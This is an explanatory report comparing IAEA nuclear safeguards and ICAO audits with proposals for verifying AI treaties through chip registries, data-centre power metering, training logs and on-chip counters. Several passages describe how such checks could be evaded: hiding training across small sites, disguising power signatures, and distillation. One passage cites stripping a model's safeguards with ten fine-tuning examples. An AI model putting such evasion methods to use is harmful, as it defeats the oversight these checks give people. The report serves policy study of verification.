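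Seals and cameras save inspectors a lot of work at power stations, where a reactor may run for 18 months between refuellings with its fuel out of reach. But they don't stop anyone from taking the material. If a seal is broken, inspectors know only that something may have happened, and they have to measure the material again, which requires the government's permission to enter.

### Pursuing a difference: an example

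At a power station, fuel comes in separate, numbered pieces, so the count should match the records exactly. Plants that handle powder, liquid or gas never get an exact match, because scales are imperfect and some material sticks to the pipes.

Suppose a plant making plutonium fuel starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium. It receives 300 kg and ships out 290 kg, so the ledger shows 50 kg left. The operator measures 48.8 kg. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

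MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

MUF = (40 + 300 − 290) − 48.8 = 1.2 kg

Whether a gap of 1.2 kg is worrying depends on how precisely the plant can measure. For plants of this type, the IAEA expects a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of about 0.5%, which is 1.5 kg for the 300 kg that came through. Even if nothing were stolen, a gap of 1.2 kg or more would appear in about one year out of five. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors would have to set the alarm threshold at about 2.5 kg. A theft of 8 kg, one significant quantity, would trigger the alarm almost every time.

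A thief might take only 2 kg a year. The alarm would then have only about a 38% chance of going off in any given year, so the IAEA also adds up the differences over several years. After four years the total gap should be near 8 kg. If the errors in different years are independent, the standard deviation of the total is only 3 kg, and inspectors would have about an 85% chance of noticing, but the thief would already have enough for a bomb.

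Material accounting is much less able to detect theft at large plants. For reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel, the expected accounting error is about 1%. At a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the standard deviation would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Stealing 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. Because annual accounts are nearly useless for detecting a theft of that size, inspectors at large plants depend far more on cameras, seals and accounts that the operator updates almost continuously.

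When inspectors find a gap that measurement uncertainty can't explain, they look for an innocent cause, such as a clerical mistake or a badly calibrated scale. Under the 2001 glossary, possible "anomalies" include an inconsistency of one significant quantity or more, a missing seal, and a refusal to let inspectors in. An anomaly doesn't prove theft, because someone who refuses access, for example, could be hiding a bomb programme, a trade secret or nothing.

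### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

All of this applies to material that a government has declared. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers there, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at a nuclear centre that inspectors had been visiting for years.

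Iraq had also planned to use declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash effort to recover highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. It might have made some progress before the next inspection, but the war interrupted the work.

The IAEA concluded that it had been checking whether countries' declarations were correct but had not done enough to check whether they left anything out. In 1993 the agency began a reform programme, and in May 1997 its board approved the model for an Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each country can choose to sign. A country that signs must report on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can also visit more places, often at short notice, and wipe surfaces to test for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

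With these powers the IAEA can try to reach what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It draws this conclusion when it has searched widely and found no sign of hidden material or activity. This is weaker than proof, but much stronger than the assurance it could offer about Iraq in 1990. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had an Additional Protocol in force that year. The IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 of them, and for another 61 it could vouch only for the declared material.

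Some countries with little or no nuclear material face almost no checks, because a form of agreement dating from 1974 doesn't require them to accept inspections. The IAEA's board recognised this as a weakness in 2005 and offered a stricter version. In 2024, 15 states still had the old one, and the IAEA drew no conclusion about them.

### When a state cheats or refuses

IAEA inspectors have no power to seize uranium or punish a government. If they can't resolve a problem, the agency's director general takes it to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can demand cooperation, find the state in breach of its safeguards agreement and withdraw the agency's technical help. It then reports the breach to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

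Any of the Council's five permanent members, the same five countries that keep their nuclear weapons under the NPT, can veto such action. Baruch had tried to prevent such a veto in 1946. A country closely allied with one of the five has much less to fear from being caught.

#### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but accepted inspections only in 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times and had probably made more than it admitted. The IAEA asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the treaty.

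The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which suspended its withdrawal from the NPT and, in 1994, agreed to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of a separate, secret enrichment effort. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its final withdrawal in January 2003. The Board reported it to the Council again the following month. The Council took no substantial action until 2006, when North Korea tested missiles and then its first bomb.

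The inspectors in North Korea did their job. With only a few months of access, they used chemical analysis to show that the country's declaration was false. Governments then had more than ten years to act on that finding. Their 1994 deal delayed the weapons program somewhat, but North Korea still built a nuclear bomb.

#### Iran

Inspectors also knew a good deal about Iran's uranium until June 2025. Iran had been enriching some of it to 60% uranium-235, compared with about 4.5% for the fuel used at its Bushehr power station and about 90% for weapons-grade uranium. The NPT sets no limit on enrichment, but Security Council resolutions between 2006 and 2010 had ordered Iran to suspend it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. At 60%, the stock would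 contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

Inspectors knew much less about possible secret work. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and it had not cooperated fully over signs of undeclared material and activities at several locations. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

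In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's Board passed another resolution asking for information about the uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

As of late November 2026, inspectors still had no access to Iran's bombed nuclear sites. In the previous quarter they had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026). The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the new enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether it holds any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian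 enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in July 2025 that it aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. Iran's stock has now gone unchecked for seventeen months. Satellite images are a poor substitute for inspections. They showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

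Iran says it will resume inspections when conditions permit but cannot discuss them while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) reports that Iran has also asked the IAEA to protect its information and complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for details of its programme. Iran may be using the threat as an excuse. But any government in its position would worry, much as the Soviet Union did in 1946, that an inspector's report could help an enemy choose targets.

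In September 2026 the agency reported Iran to the Security Council. Rowe (2026) noted in *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council for breaching nuclear agreement* that sanctions and asset freezes could follow, but thought meaningful action unlikely. IAEA director general Grossi asked for immediate access at a Council meeting in October (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026) and was still waiting a month later. Iran's parliament has been debating whether to leave the NPT (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

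### Has the IAEA failed?

A critic could call the IAEA a failed model because its inspectors missed Iraq's programme, could not stop North Korea's, and have lost track of enough Iranian uranium for perhaps ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. A government that wants a weapon can work in secret, or learn what it needs while in the treaty and then leave.

Defenders of the system reply that very few countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Only North Korea joined the NPT as a non-nuclear member and later built a bomb. South Africa built six bombs before joining, took them apart, and then let inspectors check its records.

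Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, which is good evidence that something has worked, but it doesn't show how much inspection contributed. Most of the treaty's members never had a serious weapons programme, and inspection can't have prevented a bomb in a country that never wanted one.

Other causes explain several important cases better. South Korea and Taiwan both explored nuclear weapons in the 1970s and stopped mainly because the United States, which protected them, insisted. West Germany and Japan could also rely on American protection. Sweden had a weapons programme in the 1950s and gave it up before signing the NPT because its leaders came to doubt that a small arsenal would be worth the cost and risk.

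Export controls have also slowed countries seeking nuclear weapons. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales. But controls did not stop the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who took enrichment designs from a Dutch company and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

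Inspection probably deserves credit for the narrower fact that no state is known to have built a bomb from material diverted from comprehensive safeguards while inspectors still had normal access. To avoid inspection, Iraq had to build secret plants, which cost more and take longer, and North Korea had to expel the inspectors, which warns other countries.

Inspection also helps governments that don't want a bomb but fear that a neighbour might want one. Argentina and Brazil both ran secretive nuclear programmes under military rule. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's plants and also brought in the IAEA. Their new civilian governments had decided to end the rivalry before inspections began, and the inspections gave each side a way to check that the other was keeping to that decision.

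These methods also support each other. Exporters can insist on safeguards because the IAEA exists to carry them out, and inspectors have more influence when a country needs foreign fuel. American pressure on an ally works better when the US has reliable information about what the ally is doing. Inspection's share of the effect would be hard to quantify, but it has depended on the other methods more than any of them has, and a new agency that copied only the inspectors would lack that support.

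## Inspecting computing power instead of uranium

IAEA inspectors can weigh and measure uranium, but an AI model is a file. It gives off no radiation, and even a very large one fits on a few hard drives in a backpack. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history, and lists this difference as a common objection to the comparison. If inspectors can't find a model, an agency built like the IAEA would seem to have nothing to inspect.

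The usual proposal is for inspectors to look for AI chips, as the counterpart of enriched uranium or plutonium. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors working together for months, and they are bulky, expensive and hard to make. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons to focus on chips: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict who buys the chips, and anyone can count the operations a chip performs. The alternatives look worse because, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), electricity has too many other uses to serve as a measure of AI work, while data and algorithms take up too little space.

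### Who makes the chips

Advanced AI chips depend on only a few companies. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging that joins them to their memory. The memory comes from three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, and that governments could track every new chip or, in the worst case, halt production.

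Judged by the number of manufacturers, chips are easier to control than nuclear technology. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of equipment on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, compared with one to three for many steps in making AI chips. This advantage may be temporary. Ansari thinks it is already shrinking, and export controls give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

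An inspector who finds a chip learns very little, because the same chip can train a forbidden model one day and answer customers' questions the next. The American consultants of 1946 had the same problem with uranium mines. But chips are harder to inspect because a finished calculation leaves no trace on them, whereas enrichment leaves traces that inspectors can find later. Inspectors would have to watch the chips at work or make developers keep records that outsiders could test afterwards.

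Baker and colleagues adapted their scheme for inspecting computing power from one the IAEA uses. A government could cheat by describing its declared work falsely, by running undeclared work in a data centre that inspectors know about, or by using one they don't know about. Inspectors have to cover all three, because a cheating government will pick whichever is easiest.

### How many chips a training run needs

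Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than 10^26 operations, a level that Belfield describes as a common trigger for extra scrutiny in 2024. Suppose also that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, manages in practice. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so:

Operations per chip per day = 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19

Chip-days needed = 10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million

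Chips needed for a 100-day run = 2.9 million ÷ 100 ≈ 29,000

At about one kilowatt per chip, the run would draw 29 megawatts for more than three months. The chips would be a lot of equipment to hide in one place, but they would make up only about one in 700 of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten report worldwide.

### Counting and locating the chips

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location, starting at the factory. Inspectors would then visit data centres and check the chips there against the registry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, proposes both measures. It also suggests cameras and perimeter controls where inspectors would visit too rarely to catch someone moving chips.

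A registry would detect missing chips, but it would not show how the others were being used. It would also start with a large gap, because companies have already sold millions of unregistered chips. Using figures from the research group Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a known company. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, more than thirty times the number needed for the example run. Many chips with a known owner also have no known location. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the chips, though it was only looking for large sites.

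No international registry exists in 2026. The closest proposal is the US Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exporters to verify where their chips are, to stop smuggling to China. One option in the bill is a "ping", in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 300 km away. A slow reply is inconclusive because the network may just be busy. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that engineers have already demonstrated the method on H100s.

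The industry is divided over whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account.

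The bill would also allow "periodic" site audits in place of pings. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a company can move the evidence if it knows when auditors are coming. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is good. It applies more to chips than to enrichment plants because a truck can carry a lot of chips.

Smugglers have already shown they can get enough chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and similar chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips.

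A registry would expose less than most other checks, but rivals would still learn how much computing power each company had and where it was. In a war, the list could also be used to choose targets, a worry Iran has raised about nuclear inspection. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite that risk.

### Watching data centres

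Satellites are the one tool that states can use without anyone's permission, and they work well on big sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which stand out beside a fairly small building. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed all four of the smaller ones. The sample is tiny, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but the result fits the differences in cooling equipment.

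Inspectors would probably notice 29,000 chips in one building unless the owner made some effort to disguise the site. An owner willing to wait could make the site much harder to spot by using 5,000 chips for 580 days. Spreading the work over several 5,000-chip sites is another option, though it would be somewhat less efficient.

Once inspectors know about a building, they can measure its electricity use. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering customers' requests doesn't produce this rhythm, because the requests arrive at random. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding the rhythm with a simple meter that sits on the supply cable, outside the operator's control. In simulations, the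 method detected at least 96% of training runs from no more than five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only one worked. Making the amount of work vary greatly from step to step hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute samples, but a full day of measurement still exposed at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, the disguised training also needed between 93% and 267% more computing to reach the same result. If that held at full scale, the example would need at least 56,000 chips instead of 29,000.

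These numbers are encouraging for such a cheap device, but Kimpson and colleagues built the power traces from a model because they had no measurements from a real data centre with many chips. The meter also responds to a rhythm in power use, so other work with a similar cycle would set it off. Sensors attached to individual chips can pick up more detail. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes measurements on a real Nvidia H200, with training hidden among declared customer work. Kimpson and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a probe around a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, though some disguises could still fool it. But they expect that real agreements will rarely give inspectors such close access to the hardware.

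A meter on the cable exposes little beyond how busy the site is. Visits expose more, since inspectors see the layout and equipment, but inspectors can also find undeclared racks and bypassed meters. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require continuous on-site checks, and operators would have to switch off their chips where those checks could not give enough assurance. The methods for metering and inspection exist in 2026, but no international body has the right to use them at an AI data centre.

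### Checking training records

Developers already record who used which chips and for how long, for billing and planning. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing between research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. He argues that almost any limit short of shutting the chips down depends on these audited reports, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

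Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how such a log might work and then look for weaknesses in it. They conclude that the basic version is too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If a company had a million chips and the error applied to all of them, auditors could lose track of 60,000, twice what the example run needs. The IAEA has the same difficulty at large reprocessing plants.

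One way auditors can also check whether a log entry is true is to repeat part of the work. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, and the auditor reruns a randomly chosen interval with the declared data and code to see whether it produces the next saved copy. To check that the log is complete, the auditor adds up the computing that the declared work should have taken and compares the total with the power sensor readings.

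*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another check, on the data entering and leaving a data centre. A device outside the centre computes a "hash" of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data changes but from which nobody can reconstruct the data. Later, the developer has to show that the declared work produces traffic with the same code. The inspectors need to trust only their own device, not the developer's chips.

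With these records, inspectors would catch a developer who trained a larger model than it declared or used the wrong data. They would miss work on hidden chips, and Baker and colleagues say that detecting data and code designed to fool the repeated run is an unsolved problem. The records are also by far the most sensitive thing an inspector could ask for, since they include the model's weights, its training data and the company's methods. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China objected to a treaty because it would let outsiders examine this same material.

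The proposed solution is a small computing centre that both sides have inspected and trust. Tests run on the secret material inside the centre, and only a result such as "pass" or "fail" comes out. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) combines such a centre with simple monitoring hardware in the data centres. The logs already exist, but rival governments do not yet have a shared centre they trust.

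### Building the checks into chips

The most ambitious idea is for the chip to keep the record itself. An H100 already has counters that track its operations, which engineers use to find faults. Ansari considers them weak evidence against a determined cheat, because whoever controls the chip's internal software can access them. A stronger design would seal a separate security processor in a case with the AI chip to monitor everything that goes in or out. Other versions would stop the chip after a set number of operations or when its licence expired.

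In principle, these features would give inspectors the fullest view of any method, and they would work no matter how small the forbidden run became, because the monitoring happens on each chip. They could also protect secrets. Many AI chips now offer "confidential computing", which runs an agreed program on encrypted data that neither party can read. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot to test a model without the owner handing the model over. But Baker and colleagues expect that a capable attacker could break current versions.

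Old chips and chips from unregistered factories would lack the new features. Engineering also can't fully remove the problem of trust. China and the United States would each have to believe that chips designed in the other country contained no hidden means of spying. American politicians are wary too. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* stresses that the bill's text must not be read as requiring a kill switch.

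Secure counters of this kind do not exist in 2026. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If the chip companies started now, the counters would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034.

Until then, inspectors would rely heavily on people. Half of the methods Baker and colleagues recommend need no new technology: whistleblower protection, staff interviews, and ordinary spying. A large training run needs many engineers, and any of them might talk. These methods would work less well if the engineers were loyal or frightened, or if a small secret site employed very few of them.

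### An amount that keeps shrinking

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. Training it in 100 days would then require about 3,200 of today's chips instead of 29,000. Those chips would use about 3 megawatts, and a satellite analyst could easily mistake the building housing them for something else.

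Threefold a year is a reasonable central guess. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate of 2.83-fold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold. The table applies that range to the example.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Chips after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 14,500 | 7,200 | 3,600 |
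| 3 times | 9,600 | 3,200 | 1,100 |
| 6 times | 4,800 | 800 | 130 |

Even at the slowest rate, the run needs fewer than 10,000 chips within two years. Satellites become unreliable at detecting runs below roughly that size. Faster chips would reduce the number further, though each would use more power.

The rate at which computing needs fall is very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models trained with similar amounts of computing and finds yearly gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units on its capability scale, with a median of about 0.4. The trend may also depend on training runs getting larger. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two changes that help much more in large runs than in small ones. If so, a treaty that stopped training runs from growing might also slow the fall in computing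 needs, which would give inspectors more time than the table implies.

Meanwhile, the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Belfield put frontier training runs at 10^26 operations in September 2024, so two years at that rate would take them to 2.5 × 10^27. A run of that size would need more than 700,000 H100s for 100 days and draw about 700 megawatts, far more than a supermarket. Training the newest frontier models is therefore becoming easier to detect, but reproducing the abilities of last year's models in secret is getting easier too.

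This creates reasons both to raise and to lower a treaty's threshold. Ansari reports a proposal to raise the European Union's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations so that it keeps applying only to the leading models. A treaty meant to stop anyone from reaching a dangerous ability would instead have to lower its threshold every year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) accepts this and suggests that an expert panel revise the number regularly. Each reduction would bring more buildings and companies under the rules.

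The IAEA has never had to do anything like this. Its significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, depends on how plutonium nuclei split, which no laboratory can change. A clever bomb design needs somewhat less plutonium, but the amount needed doesn't fall by two-thirds every year. If it did, the significant quantity would drop to about 100 grams in four years.

### Copies, pupils and later improvements

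All of this concerns training. Once a model exists, people can spread and improve it with very little computing.

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so it doesn't create the kind of shortfall that may reveal a theft of plutonium. Open-weight models can be downloaded without any theft. Gomes notes that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free programs let people run smaller ones on home computers, where cloud companies can't monitor them. Gomes also cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples and less than 20 cents. The method also worked on a closed model, through the retraining service that its developer sold, so keeping weights secret is only a partial defence.

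Developers can also train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the computing power, so its training run may fall well below a treaty's threshold. The company that owns the larger model might notice many suspicious questions, but a data-centre inspector probably wouldn't.

A model can also improve after its main training, when developers train it further on particular skills, connect it to tools or let it use more computing on each answer. MIRI's draft treaty tries to cover this with a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training. Reaching that limit would take 29 of the chips in the example running for 100 days. No satellite could find so few chips, so the draft would monitor any group of more than about 16. That monitoring would require inspectors, or at least paperwork,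 in many ordinary offices and universities.

### Which promises could inspectors verify?

The easiest promise to check is that a known data centre is switched off, because inspectors can cut the power at one point and watch that it stays cut. This is also the most expensive promise to keep. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-specialist's survey from December, concludes that a pause in training agreed today would probably have to rely on shutdowns, because the tools that would let data centres reopen under supervision aren't ready.

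A ban on extremely large training runs could probably also be verified fairly soon. A run of 10^27 operations needs about 290,000 H100 chips for 100 days. A government would have great difficulty hiding that many, because satellites, electricity use, chip sales or employees could reveal them. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding even 100,000 chips at one site would be difficult, though they don't rule it out if the owner is careful enough.

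Whether inspectors could enforce a limit of 10^26 operations depends on where the chips are. In declared data centres, they could probably catch a violation using meters and repeated runs, once these methods have had a few years of development and testing. Hidden sites are a bigger problem, because inspectors might find one with 29,000 chips but could easily miss six with 5,000 each. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, which about 290 chips could reach in 100 days, would be unenforceable without a nearly complete register of the world's chips.

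Some researchers would rather have governments promise not to train models and to use their chips only to run approved ones. Inspectors could then take a sample of a data centre's answers and check that an approved model reproduces them. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying only on this approach. A limit on the size of training runs is harder to check, but it allows some training, so companies and governments may find it much easier to accept.

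Inspectors mostly could not verify promises about what people do with a model. They could confirm that a developer had run an agreed safety test on a declared model, but could not rule out that someone was using a downloaded model to plan an attack, or that a laboratory had reached a certain ability with less computing power. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is also pessimistic about verifying detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where governments would be unlikely to welcome inspectors. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, starts from the same need to turn broad aims into specific claims that somebody can check.

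Inspectors will not always be able to verify the promises they can verify now. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold a fixed limit on computing power or AI ability indefinitely. They see inspection as a way to monitor the newest models, so that governments can understand what those models can do and prepare defences before everyone else has such models. Governments that needed more time could restrict chip manufacturing, or even the experiments that make training more efficient. Inspectors would then have to monitor what researchers were studying as well as what the largest data centres were running.

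## Civil aviation and the agency that audits governments

ICAO's auditors visit government offices to check whether officials are supervising airlines, pilots and airports properly. They don't inspect airliners themselves. One of the main designs for an AI agency copies this arrangement, partly because it would keep foreign inspectors out of developers' data centres and away from their model weights.

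### The Chicago conference of 1944

Governments came to Chicago because they wanted airlines flying again after the war, not because of any single crash. According to ICAO's history of the conference, officials in Canada, Britain and the United States were seriously discussing post-war aviation by the spring of 1942, and Roosevelt and Churchill took up the subject at Quebec in August 1943. The governments had earlier treaties to build on. Thirty-three states belonged to a commission under the Paris Convention of 1919, and eleven had ratified a similar convention signed in Havana in 1928.

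The main dispute was commercial. American airlines, above all Pan Am, had prospered during the war, while nearly all European airlines had stopped flying or were barely operating. The United States wanted open competition, or "freedom in the air", while Britain wanted "order in the air", with limits on how often each country's airlines could fly a route. Canada, which ended up as mediator, had already drafted a treaty for an international authority that would authorise airlines, according to *Back to the Future* by IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation.

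Delegates from 52 states met at the Stevens Hotel in Chicago on 1 November 1944. By 20 November the Americans and the British were deadlocked over a general formula for sharing out air traffic, and an exchange of telegrams between Roosevelt and Churchill did not settle it. The conference therefore moved the question from the main treaty to two optional agreements. One let airlines fly over a country or stop there to refuel. The other also let them pick up and set down paying passengers, but few governments joined it, and most ended up negotiating routes in pairs.

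The delegates signed the convention on 7 December, the 37th and last day of the conference. Roosevelt and Churchill considered it a failure because it left routes and market shares unsettled. The Soviet Union had recalled its delegation on the way to Chicago, objecting to the presence of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, and did not join ICAO until 1970. ICAO could manage without Soviet membership because airliners that stayed within Soviet territory did not endanger passengers elsewhere.

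This was only 18 months before Baruch presented his atomic plan, and aircraft were a dangerous technology in 1944. But the delegates left military aircraft out of the treaty, and every government stood to gain from common rules immediately. A pilot who crosses five borders needs the same radio procedures in each country, whether or not the governments trust one another.

### Standards and certificates

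ICAO writes the standards, and governments apply them. The standards are set out in annexes to the convention, which cover matters such as pilot licences, airworthiness and accident investigation. There were twelve draft annexes in 1944 and there are nineteen now. Article 1 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), in the Supreme Court of the Philippines' copy, recognises each state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace.

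Suppose a Kenyan airline wants to fly to Mumbai. Kenya's aviation authority licenses the pilots and certifies that the aircraft is fit to fly. India must accept those documents if Kenya's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. This rule, called mutual recognition, is Article 33 of the treaty (FCDO, 1953). Without it, the airline might need a separate safety approval from every country it flies to. Indian officials can still search the aircraft and check its papers when it lands.

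A government that can't meet a standard, or prefers its own rule, may depart from it if it notifies ICAO of the difference. When ICAO amends a standard, a government that won't follow the change has 60 days to notify ICAO, which must then tell all the other members. An aircraft that falls short of an airworthiness standard has the shortcoming noted on its certificate, and it may fly abroad only with the permission of the countries it enters.

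The right to file a difference makes ICAO much easier to join, because no government has to accept every rule in advance. But the arrangement depends on governments reporting their own failings. Indian officials can read Kenya's regulations, but they can't easily tell from abroad whether Kenyan inspectors are doing their job.

### Auditing the regulators

For decades governments mostly took one another's word on aviation safety oversight. The United States began assessing foreign regulators in the early 1990s, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) extended its own audits to all member states in 1999. By January 2025 ICAO had carried out audit work in 187 of its 193 member states.

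The auditors work through a standard list of questions. Some concern what a government has set up, such as aviation laws, a regulator and trained staff. Others concern what it does with them: whether it licenses airlines properly, keeps watching them afterwards, and makes them fix problems. The score is a simple percentage:

Effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

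Governments scored an average of 68.67% for 2022 to 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. A country with 600 applicable questions would reach that score with 412 satisfactory answers. Governments scored only 57.14% on resolving safety problems and 56.05% on accident investigation. Passing an aviation law is evidently easier than hiring good inspectors and acting on what they find. ICAO also postponed ten audit activities at governments' request.

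Auditors sometimes find that a government is letting an airline or airport operate below minimum requirements, putting international flights at immediate risk. ICAO calls this a "significant safety concern" and sends the details to every member. It also publishes countries' overall safety scores, but the results of its separate security audits stay confidential, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

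ICAO can do little more than this itself. It cannot close a country's airspace or shut down a route, according to Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021). ICAO also describes one narrow exception in the convention, which requires members to keep an airline out of their airspace if the airline defies the final ruling in a dispute between states.

### Permission to land

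National governments do most of the enforcing. Under Article 6 of the convention, a scheduled airline needs a country's permission to fly into it. Governments would probably have given up some of this control if the United States had won its argument for open skies in 1944. Its failure to do so disappointed Roosevelt and Churchill, but it left governments with a strong means of enforcing safety rules.

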